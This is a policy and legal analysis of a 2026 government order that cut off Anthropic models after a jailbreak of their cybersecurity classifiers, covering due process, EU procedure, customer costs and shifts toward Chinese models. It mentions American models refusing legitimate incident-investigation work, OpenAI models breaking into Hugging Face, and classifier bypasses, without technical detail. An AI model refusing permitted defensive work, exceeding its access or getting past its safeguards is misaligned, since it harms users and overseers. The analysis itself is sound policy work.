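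Other official statements suggest that much of the analysis came after the order. According to the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote when the controls ended that officials had worked with Anthropic over the past two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Those two weeks began after the order. He also cited his bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business, but Commerce does not seem to have published it. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler described the controls as a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. If so, officials had no such standards to apply on June 12.

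### Who should test the model

CAISI is the obvious choice for judging what a bypass adds. Its agreements with developers let it test models before and after release, and Lutnick made it the industry's main contact in government for testing, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. CAISI can also get problems fixed without an order. It and its British counterpart found a range of weaknesses in earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen the classifiers. But CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order, so any staff who doubted the case for the order would have had to contradict their own secretary to say so.

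The president's executive order of June 2 split model testing among several agencies, including the National Security Agency, instead of putting CAISI at the centre. The NSA is well placed to judge whether a foreign group is likely to use a model soon, but it is less suited to decide alone whether the public should lose access. The Center for AI Safety notes a Financial Times report that the NSA uses Mythos to conduct cyberattacks, so the agency might benefit if its targets could not use the same model to find flaws in their own systems.

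Outside evaluators have no department to defend, but the choice of evaluator can still be disputed. Moussouris helped negotiate export-control exemptions for defensive security work and sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. Kahn reports that an unnamed source nonetheless told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have inflamed the situation. Her politics have no bearing on whether GPT-5.5 can find a particular flaw, but officials who disliked her conclusion had an excuse to ignore it because Anthropic had chosen her and she signed the letter against the order. Ignoring it would be harder if the government and developers had agreed on a list of evaluators before any dispute began.

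Amazon had its own interests, since it competes with Anthropic and has invested at least $13 billion in it. Officials should still take such a warning seriously, and criminal law has a sensible way of handling tips. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs. The Supreme Court thought the letter alone would not have justified a search warrant, but upheld the warrant because investigators had first confirmed some of the details. Amazon's report deserved more weight because it came from a named, expert source, and it was also much easier to check. Someone at CAISI with a Fable 5 account could have repeated the test on Friday morning and then tried the same code on GPT-5.5.

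Anthropic's comparison with other models deserves the same treatment, because the company ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back.

### Evidence that officials cannot publish

Evidence about likely attackers will sometimes be secret, but a developer may be able to respond to a summary. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets, relying partly on classified material. The Ninth Circuit held that Treasury should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by providing an unclassified summary or giving access to a lawyer with a security clearance. But the court also decided that neither step would have changed the outcome, so the ruling on this point did little to help the charity.

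A summary of the evidence has to be specific enough for the company to check. Suppose officials had suspected in June that a China-linked group was using Mythos 5. Anthropic would have learned almost nothing from a warning that foreign actors might have access. If officials had said that someone misused a partner's account within three days of the launch, the company could have searched its logs, and the government would not have had to reveal how it knew. When even that much detail would expose a source, an evaluator with a security clearance could examine the evidence and advise a judge on whether it supported the order, though the company would have to trust someone it could not question.

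### How sure officials should be

A standard of proof determines how sure a decision-maker must be of the facts, not how large a risk must be to justify a cut-off. Officials might be almost certain that a model has a one-in-fifty chance of causing a catastrophe, and that could be ample reason to withdraw the model. If the law required them to show that the catastrophe would probably happen, they could almost never act to prevent unlikely disasters.

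Reasonable grounds should be enough for an order that lasts a few days. Officials would need a bypass that a second team had reproduced, and someone with technical knowledge would have to explain in writing what the bypass added and why the danger was urgent. Officials would also have to state which milder measures they had considered, but a full comparison with other models could wait for the hearing.

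To keep the model offline for longer, the government should have to show that each of the five claims is more likely true than not. American courts call this standard a preponderance of the evidence, and aviation law already uses it for the full appeal after an emergency order. For the claim about harm, the government would have to prove that a serious and imminent risk exists, but not that an attack will follow.

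Congress could set a higher standard of proof, but probably should not. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state could confine a mentally ill man indefinitely. It refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric predictions are too uncertain to meet that standard. A company's sales matter less than a person's freedom, and the science of testing AI models is much younger than psychiatry. A very high standard might leave a dangerous model online because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger precisely.

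### The five claims applied to the June order

| Claim | Status for Fable 5 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can get past the safeguards | Shown | Amazon demonstrated a technique, and Anthropic built a classifier to block it |
| The bypass gives attackers a real added ability | Disputed | Sacks said the jailbreak was serious; Anthropic and Moussouris say it exposed only routine defensive work |
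| Other available models do not offer the same | Disputed | Anthropic's tests found the same abilities elsewhere; an official said no other model reached the level of Mythos |
| Serious harm is likely, and likely soon | Asserted, but never addressed with evidence | Lutnick cited a risk of diversion without particulars |
| No milder measure would do | Barely addressed | Officials say they asked for a fix first; they have not explained why they rejected other options |

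Officials can fairly say that a shutdown was not their first choice. Sacks described their demand for a fix, and Uren cites an official's claim that the administration had also tried to persuade Anthropic to delay the launch. But officials had options between an immediate fix and a worldwide licence requirement. For example, they could have asked Anthropic to send all coding requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 until a new classifier was ready. Programmers would have complained, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

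An order lasting a few days might have met the lower standard if someone in government had reproduced Amazon's result and recorded a reason to think it went beyond what GPT-5.5 could do. An 18-day order would not have met the higher standard on the public evidence.

Mythos 5 needs a separate assessment because it had no cybersecurity safeguards to bypass. The case against it would have to be that the wrong people could use it, and officials had somewhat more evidence for this. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*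 that officials considered export controls at that point but held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access.

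## Who decides, and how an order is challenged, narrowed and lifted

The dispute over the South Korean company ended without an order after Anthropic addressed officials' specific concern by revoking one organisation's access. In June, Anthropic had much less guidance. Lutnick told it to apply for a licence, but did not say what it would have to change to get one or who would read its arguments.

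A defined channel would answer those questions before a dispute starts. It has six parts:

- a named authority that issues the order and answers for it
- a written order with reasons
- a contact who receives the developer's rebuttal
- deadlines for the government as well as the developer
- criteria for lifting the order
- an appeal to someone who did not sign it

The Commerce Department already runs a rough version of this process, mostly for foreign companies. Its Entity List names businesses that others may not supply with certain items without a licence. Under part 744 of the export regulations, a listed company can ask in writing to be removed. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury must reply with a written decision. The request is unlikely to succeed, because removal takes a unanimous vote, while adding a company takes only a majority.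 The company cannot appeal further within the department. An American developer that receives an "is informed" letter has no published procedure like the one available to a listed Chinese chipmaker.

### How the June order narrowed and then ended

The June 12 order was in writing, but Commerce may have conveyed its most important term by phone. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the letter would take the models offline altogether, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, Commerce wanted a general shutdown but wrote down a licence requirement for foreigners. That would weaken the argument that Anthropic itself chose to stop serving Americans. It would also mean that a court reading the letter would have seen a narrower order than officials intended.

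Anthropic's engineers came to Washington hoping to show that they had already fixed the problem. The same official said that CAISI and the NSA told them the changes were not good enough, and that the heads of several agencies gradually approved further changes. Anthropic says CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. These accounts could both be true if CAISI admired the safeguards as a whole but thought the first patch for Amazon's technique was too weak. The government has not published a written decision, though a short one would have settled the point.

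Lifting the order also involved far more people than imposing it. Lutnick signed the first letter, at Trump's direction, within about a day of Amazon's warning, but several agencies had to approve the fixes before he withdrew it. Such caution may be reasonable for a dangerous model, but without a deadline, any one agency could prolong the shutdown by asking for another fix.

Lutnick narrowed the order on June 26 in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex named the partners. Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks and a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols and standards, but he did not describe either. Axios reported that he also kept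 the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope" of the controls. There are no public criteria for which organisations were included on the list.

The partial release was sensible because it gave some defenders their tools back while the argument over Fable 5 went on. But it came two weeks into the shutdown. Officials could have considered a list of approved users on the first day, when Anthropic already knew which organisations had access to Mythos 5.

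Lutnick withdrew the controls in the June 30 letter, also addressed to Brown, and listed three commitments by Anthropic. The company would search for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with officials on protocols and standards, both for its existing models and for later ones. Spencer Fane quotes the final paragraph, in which Commerce keeps the right to reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The firm points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal if he did so.

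A breach is hard to recognise because the detailed terms are not public. Anthropic has said it will "quickly" investigate significant jailbreaks and notify officials. If its staff confirmed one on a Monday and reported it on Friday, Lutnick could treat the delay as a broken promise or accept it.

The commitments also cover more than the order did. Lutnick had restricted two models because of a risk of diversion, and he lifted the restriction after Anthropic agreed to cooperate on models that did not yet exist. Anthropic has promised the government early access to such models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for joint research. It may have given up little, since it had been doing similar testing with the government for nearly two years. But Trump had made pre-release cooperation voluntary for AI developers, and for Anthropic it is now a condition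 of keeping these two models free of controls.

### Executive Order 14409 and its classified benchmark

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before Commerce acted. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, provides for a review before release. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

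All of this is voluntary. Trump specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing a model. That section gives agencies no new licensing power, but it does not ban licensing, and elsewhere in the order Trump preserved their existing legal authority. Commerce could therefore send its letter without violating the order, even though the letter worked much like a licensing rule. A developer could not have enforced the order anyway, because Trump included the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

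The review is also of little use once a model is on sale, which is when Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak. Trump told officials to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which might have accepted a report like Amazon's. But in August CISA reduced the clearinghouse to a service that sorts reports for an existing platform, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

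Trump left "covered frontier model" undefined, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the benchmark's test and threshold are both classified. The White House said in early August that it had finished the wider framework on time but would not publish it. Trump's order does not classify the framework, but an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

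Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to people briefed at the White House and cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and neither phrase has a clear definition. Various officials, rather than a single office, review each model. During the review, the framework restricts employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed access logs. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that companies saw the final text at a meeting in early August but could not scan or photograph it, so they are working largely from memory. The document was still secret on October 6, when Gold (2026) wrote about it in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

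Officials have fair reasons to keep the test secret. A developer could tune a model to score just under a published threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn what the United States considers dangerous. Neither reason applies to the procedure, because a company could know which office to write to and when to expect an answer without learning anything about the test.

The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners. Those centres do not depend on developers for money, but they work under contract to the Pentagon, so a company in a legal fight with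 the Pentagon might doubt their independence. A second set of testers would still make errors easier to find.

More officials have since taken an interest. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* identifies Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair of a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A developer that received a letter like Lutnick's today might not know which of these officials it had to persuade.

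### GPT-5.6, a restriction without an order

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The Information reported that the national cyber director's office and the White House science office had raised the national security concerns, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (TechSpot, 2026).

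CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after 13 days. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and he praised the government's technical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

A source described the outcome as a green light. A White House official disputed that in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official is probably right about the law, and OpenAI could have refused. But Commerce was still keeping a competitor's model offline, which would have put pressure on OpenAI to comply even if officials never mentioned it.

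OpenAI would have found it hard to challenge the request in court. Judges normally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and a request has none. The government issued no order and may not have recorded its reasons. OpenAI also needed the same officials' goodwill for its next model, so it had little to gain from suing.

The Supreme Court has sometimes treated a government "request" as coercion. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book wholesaler lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about them. The wholesaler stopped selling the books, and their publishers sued. The commission said it was only giving advice, but the Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

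OpenAI's customers would have more trouble than those publishers did. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Court held that the users lacked standing because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and the users could not show that officials had caused any particular removal. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) cites both the government's request for a phased release and the company's own uncertainty about how people might use such a capable model. A customer left off the list could not easily prove which reason was responsible. Both cases were also about speech, so they would help only if a court treated a model's output as speech.

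Anthropic was in a similar position with Mythos 5, which remained informally restricted even after Lutnick withdrew the controls. From June 30 no one needed a licence for either model, but Anthropic said that day that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to other American and foreign partners.

Informal requests have advantages. Most prospective users of GPT-5.6 had never had access to it, so the delay was much less disruptive than the loss of Fable 5. The talks may also have produced better safeguards than a letter from Commerce would have. If every request needed the formality of an order, officials might issue more orders. They could instead put each request in writing, with a reason and an expiry date, and still keep most of the flexibility. A company could then show its customers, or a judge, what the government had asked for.

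### The senators' nine questions

On August 3, five Democratic senators asked for most of the missing rules in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They sent it to six officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

| | What the senators asked about | What was public by early December |
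|---|---|---|
| 1 | The process and standards for restricting a model | The White House has a framework for review before release, but was still withholding it in October |
| 2 | Legal powers, including export controls on foreigners inside the United States | Lutnick kept open the option of using export controls again |
| 3 | Which agencies and officials assess risk and decide | The NSA's director designates covered models; no rule names who decides on a withdrawal |
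| 4 | A role for independent experts in benchmarking | Trump's order gives them no formal role |
| 5 | Notice, rebuttal, remediation and appeal | No procedure |
| 6 | Criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions | No criteria |
| 7 | The legal basis for changes that officials ask a developer to make, and how they record them | The White House calls testing and meetings voluntary |
| 8 | How to avoid disrupting customers, allies, infrastructure operators and foreign staff | No plan |
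| 9 | Whether the restrictions encourage people to adopt Chinese models | No assessment |

The senators' fifth question comes closest to describing a complete channel. In it, they asked about notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, protection for confidential business information, timelines, standards for emergencies, "remediation pathways", and reconsideration or appeal. With a remediation pathway, the developer knows which fix would end the order. In June, for example, Commerce could have said that Fable 5 would return once a new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in, say, 99% of attempts. Anthropic would have had a target, and officials would have found it harder to ask for more after the company met it.

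In their sixth question, the senators asked how officials would distinguish isolated jailbreaks, vulnerabilities that a developer can fix, and capabilities that create an unacceptable risk. The distinction matters most for lifting an order. A developer can block one jailbreak in days, and the order should end when the fix works. No patch will remove a danger that comes from the model's underlying ability, so officials have to decide who may use the model and on what terms. Lutnick treated the June problem as partly a fixable flaw and partly a dangerous capability. He waited for a new classifier for Fable 5 and approved a list of users for Mythos 5, but he never explained the difference.

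The seventh question covers cases like GPT-5.6. The senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they request changes to a model, formally or informally, especially if they hint at export controls. They also asked how officials record those requests under public records laws. If the "many changes" to GPT-5.6 were discussed but never written down, other developers cannot find out what the government expects, and Congress cannot check whether officials asked more of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

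No reply to the letter appears to be public. The senators could not compel one because they were in the minority party. When Democrats take over the committees in January, they will be able to subpoena documents and witnesses.

### The European Union's procedure

The European Union has written down much of what the senators were asking for. The Commission, its executive arm, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It focuses on "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The Act sets out the steps it can take:

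1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can demand access through an API or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts. It must give the provider its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline.
3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, either before demanding access or before the Commission asks for any measures.
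4. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

A provider that ignores a request for measures risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That makes it much closer to an order than the request OpenAI received in June.

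Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that EU law already gives companies whose products face a ban or recall. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider without delay what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. Before acting, the Commission must give the provider at least 10 working days to be heard. In an urgent case it can act immediately, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

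If Lutnick had given Anthropic 10 working days from June 12 to respond, the company would have had until June 26, and both models would have stayed online unless he claimed urgency. He almost certainly would have claimed it. He would then have had to give Anthropic exact grounds that evening and a hearing soon afterwards. The European rule sets no date for that hearing, which is a weakness because "as soon as possible" might mean two days or two months.

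The Act is also vague about how serious a danger must be. To ask for mitigation, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A recall is far more drastic, but Article 93 requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission investigates, hears the objections and decides, much as Lutnick did. Here, though, a provider can then go to the EU's General Court, normally within two months. Suing does not suspend the measure, but the provider can ask the court to suspend it while the case continues.

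The Commission's handling of commitments also compares well with Lutnick's letter of June 30. A formal decision would specify which promises bound Anthropic, and the company could challenge that decision in court.

The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026, and by early December it had announced no restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed hacking incidents, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

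The companies may argue that the Act does not apply because it exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests that went wrong. The argument is strong for OpenAI's research prototype, which never went on sale, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe when the break-in happened.

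## Damage to customers and commerce, and how to limit it

In an urgent case, even the European rules let officials cut off a model first and hear the developer afterwards. Customers lose the model in the meantime, whether or not the order turns out to be justified. No public total exists for their losses during the 18 days in June. From the available figures, direct losses appear to have been modest, largely because Fable 5 was so new.

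### What the 18 days cost

Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout, as Fortune (2026) reported the day after the order. Customers had used Fable 5 for three days at most, so they could go back to what they had used the week before. The research firm Forrester thought this limited the direct loss, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on how the shutdown affected the market.

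Hammond's *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. Hammond gives no figure for the lost sales, but spending data from the payments company Ramp allow a rough guess. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. If Fable 5 would have earned the same share of Anthropic's revenue in June, and revenue is held at May's level, the 18 days offline cost Anthropic about $260 million in sales. The true figure could be higher, because people rush to try a new model, or lower, because many customers presumably paid for Opus 4.8 instead.

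Customers' losses are harder to estimate. Legion LegalTech called the harm existential, but no court has tested that claim. Greenberg Traurig warned that customers that had built Fable 5 into internal tools might also have to stop foreign employees and contractors from using the model through those tools. That burden would have continued after the shutdown if Commerce had restored the models for Americans only.

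Security teams may have lost the most, because Anthropic offered them no equal substitute for Mythos 5. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that signatories of the June 14 letter argued the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. This was a prediction, and no one seems to have identified a break-in that Mythos 5 would have prevented. Teams that already had the earlier Mythos model could presumably keep using it. The clearest case among allied governments is Britain, whose AI Security Institute lost access to models it had helped test before launch.

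The damage would have been much worse if customers had come to depend on the models. In April, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) described how the Pentagon's ban affected military contractors that had used Claude for much longer. They had written and tested code with it throughout their products, and often could not tell which lines it had produced. Some expected to need at least six months to replace Claude. The associations were supporting Anthropic in court, so they had reason to stress the difficulty, but a tool probably does get harder to remove the longer a company has used it. The June shutdown is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if officials withdrew a model that hospitals had relied on for a year.

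Much of the June commentary on the cost was forecasting. The forecasting company FutureSearch put Anthropic's value at about $627 billion in its pessimistic case during the shutdown, then raised that to about $720 billion once the order ended. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's prospectus warns that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of an actual loss.

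### Whether the order pushed customers towards Chinese models

In their August letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand, five senators wrote that a Chinese lab on the Entity List "saw its stock price roughly double" after the order. They did not name the lab, but the description fits Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, whose shares did roughly double. On Monday, June 15, the shares rose by as much as 48% in Hong Kong, the financial outlet 券商中国 reported in *盘中大涨近48%，AI产业链异动* (2026), and its figures imply a price of about HK$1,097 before the weekend. By June 24 the shares had closed at HK$2,174 (Dina, *Zhipu share sale*, 2026), 98% above that price.

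The order was not the only cause of the rise in Zhipu's shares. The company opened its new model, GLM-5.2, to subscribers on June 13, and JPMorgan raised its target price for the shares two days later. They had already risen more than ninefold since the company listed in January. Huxiu's *Claude Fable5被禁引市场分化* (2026) compares Zhipu with a Chinese rival, MiniMax. By June 18, Zhipu had gained 91% since the shutdown and MiniMax only 25%. If investors had been reacting only to the prospect of customers abandoning American models, MiniMax should have done better, although JPMorgan had also just downgraded it.

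Share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do, so usage data are better evidence. Much of that data comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between more than 400 models. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the number at the end of May. The article attributes part of the surge to the order, but its main example, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, switched to save money.

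*Quantitative Analysis* breaks OpenRouter's June traffic down by developer. The last column below adds up its figures for Zhipu, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week | Anthropic | Zhipu | Five Chinese developers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| June 9–15 | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| June 16–22 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| June 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The combined Chinese share barely changed, so Zhipu gained mostly at the expense of other Chinese developers, especially DeepSeek, and not, as the blog post concludes, by taking Anthropic's customers. (The zeros seem to leave out an older Zhipu model, which had between 1% and 2% of the traffic.) Anthropic's share fell by three percentage points from its peak in launch week, but its models handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable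 5 came out. OpenRouter's users can change models in minutes, so a rush away from American models should have been visible there first.

American companies had also been moving to Chinese models for months. Quartz (2026) reports that they sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in every week from February 8, peaking at 46%. OpenRouter's analyst estimated that the open Chinese models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the top American ones. By mid-July the share had reached 58%, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). The order may have contributed to that rise, but GLM-5.2 went on sale in the same weeks at a fraction of Fable 5's price, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

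Spending across American business changed much less. Ramp found that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June, and the share rose again in August. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of businesses that buy AI were customers of platforms offering open models, many of them Chinese, in July, up from 4.5% in January. The increase from June to July was 0.2 percentage points, slightly below the monthly average for the first half of the year. Nolan also reports that Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Thomson Reuters' technology chief explained that companies do not need ever larger and more expensive models.

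The evidence so far does not support the claim that the order drove American customers to Chinese models in large numbers. Foreign customers may have responded differently, since the order named them, but Ramp's data leave them out. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, describes developers around the world reconsidering their dependence on American technology. A bank in Frankfurt that began reconsidering in June might not act until its contract came up for renewal, so the effect could take a year or more to appear.

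The senators also cited a company that turned to a Chinese model for a reason other than a withdrawal order. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing the work. Strict safeguards can therefore drive away defenders too, which matters when officials ask for stricter ones as a condition of keeping a model online.

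### What it costs to leave a dangerous model online

Defenders of the June order can point out that the interruption was short and the losses were small compared with those from a major cyberattack. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide. Eliminating a 3% chance of another NotPetya would be worth about $300 million, slightly more than the rough estimate of Anthropic's lost sales.

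That calculation leaves out customers' losses and any lasting damage to trust in American suppliers. It also assumes that the shutdown reduced the danger. The order added very little safety if attackers could have got the same help from GPT-5.5, but if the jailbreak had opened up all of Mythos 5's abilities, the order was probably worth the losses it caused.

The balance also changes over time, so a shutdown that was sensible on June 12 could have become wasteful by June 20. On the first evening, officials may know almost nothing about a jailbreak and have good reason to be cautious. Two weeks later, they should know much more, while the developer is still losing sales, perhaps $14 million a day in June.

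### Narrower orders

Officials can often do less damage by restricting one capability than by withdrawing the whole model. If Opus 4.8 had temporarily taken over Fable 5's programming requests and nothing else, a lawyer using Fable 5 to draft a contract would have noticed no difference.

Attackers may find a way around such a restriction, as Amazon's researchers did with the original safeguards. Officials can compensate by restricting a wider range of requests, so that the classifier only has to recognise programming, not malicious programming. Defenders then lose much of what made the model useful to them. The restriction also offers little protection if the model's danger does not come from an identifiable kind of request, for instance because the model acts on goals of its own.

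Keeping access for vetted users helps the customers whom a capability limit hurts most. Commerce did this on June 26, two weeks after the order, for organisations using Mythos 5. One of those organisations could let unauthorised people in through carelessness or a stolen password. A short list of vetted users also favours large companies that officials already know over a start-up like Legion.

A developer can vet customers quickly only if it already knows who they are. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, in *The Off Switch*, observes that Anthropic could have kept far more people online if it had collected users' nationality, and that protecting their privacy was part of the reason it had not. Asking hundreds of millions of people for passports would be a heavy burden to impose for a rare emergency, and the resulting database would attract thieves. Developers could instead verify business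 customers that volunteer, and keep them online if the government orders a cutoff.

### Time to switch

The government gave itself far more time to stop using Claude than it gave Anthropic's customers. The Pentagon's phase-out, announced in February, allowed up to six months, while Anthropic says it got 90 minutes in June.

A memo in March gave the Pentagon's own offices and military contractors 180 days to comply, but TechNet and the other associations said that officials were pressing contractors to start within days or weeks. The memo also ruled out waivers, and only the department's chief information officer could grant a temporary exemption, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", to a unit that had no viable alternative.

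Some of the difference between February and June is reasonable. The Pentagon controlled its own copy of Claude, whereas a public wind-down of Fable 5 would have let attackers know how long they had left. A wind-down period makes sense when officials doubt a supplier's reliability, or when they can identify everyone who still has access. For a suspected jailbreak, officials could close the model to new accounts and individual subscribers at once and give established business customers another week, with close monitoring. The remaining danger would be an attacker already inside one of those businesses.

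Telling customers about an order adds almost no safety risk if the notice goes out as the order takes effect and does not describe the jailbreak. Customers need to know which models are affected, which still work, and when officials will next decide. Anthropic could answer the first two questions on the night of June 12, but only the government could have answered the third. A company may wait if it expects a decision in seven days, but without a date it has to start rebuilding its product on another model. Chamberlain Hrdlicka advises companies to find a comparable alternative for each important task in advance.

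An automatic expiry date would give customers that certainty. If the June order had lapsed after seven days unless renewed, Lutnick would have had to sign a new one on June 19 and explain what was still wrong. But a harmful model could return because an official missed a deadline or because the developer stalled until time ran out. Congress could reduce both risks by allowing renewal on fresh evidence and pausing the countdown while a developer withholds information. Officials might still renew orders out of habit, so the second renewal should probably need approval from someone outside the department.

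### Whether anyone would get compensation

Anthropic would probably not recover its lost sales under current law. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but courts rarely find a taking when officials only restrict how an owner uses it. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that miners would dig more useful metals instead. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court denied the mine owners compensation, partly because the government had not occupied the mines or used them itself.

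Compensation is even harder for an owner to win when the loss comes from trade controls. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the Federal Circuit held that the government owed nothing to a company that lost its permits to import assault rifles, because the company had entered a business that depended on official permission. Anthropic could answer that nobody needed permission to sell access to a chatbot before June 12. It would still have to explain why an 18-day interruption is a taking, when the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically one.

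Customers have a weaker claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a good price, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, so the buyer received no compensation. Customers could try to sue Anthropic instead, but commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops service because of a government order.

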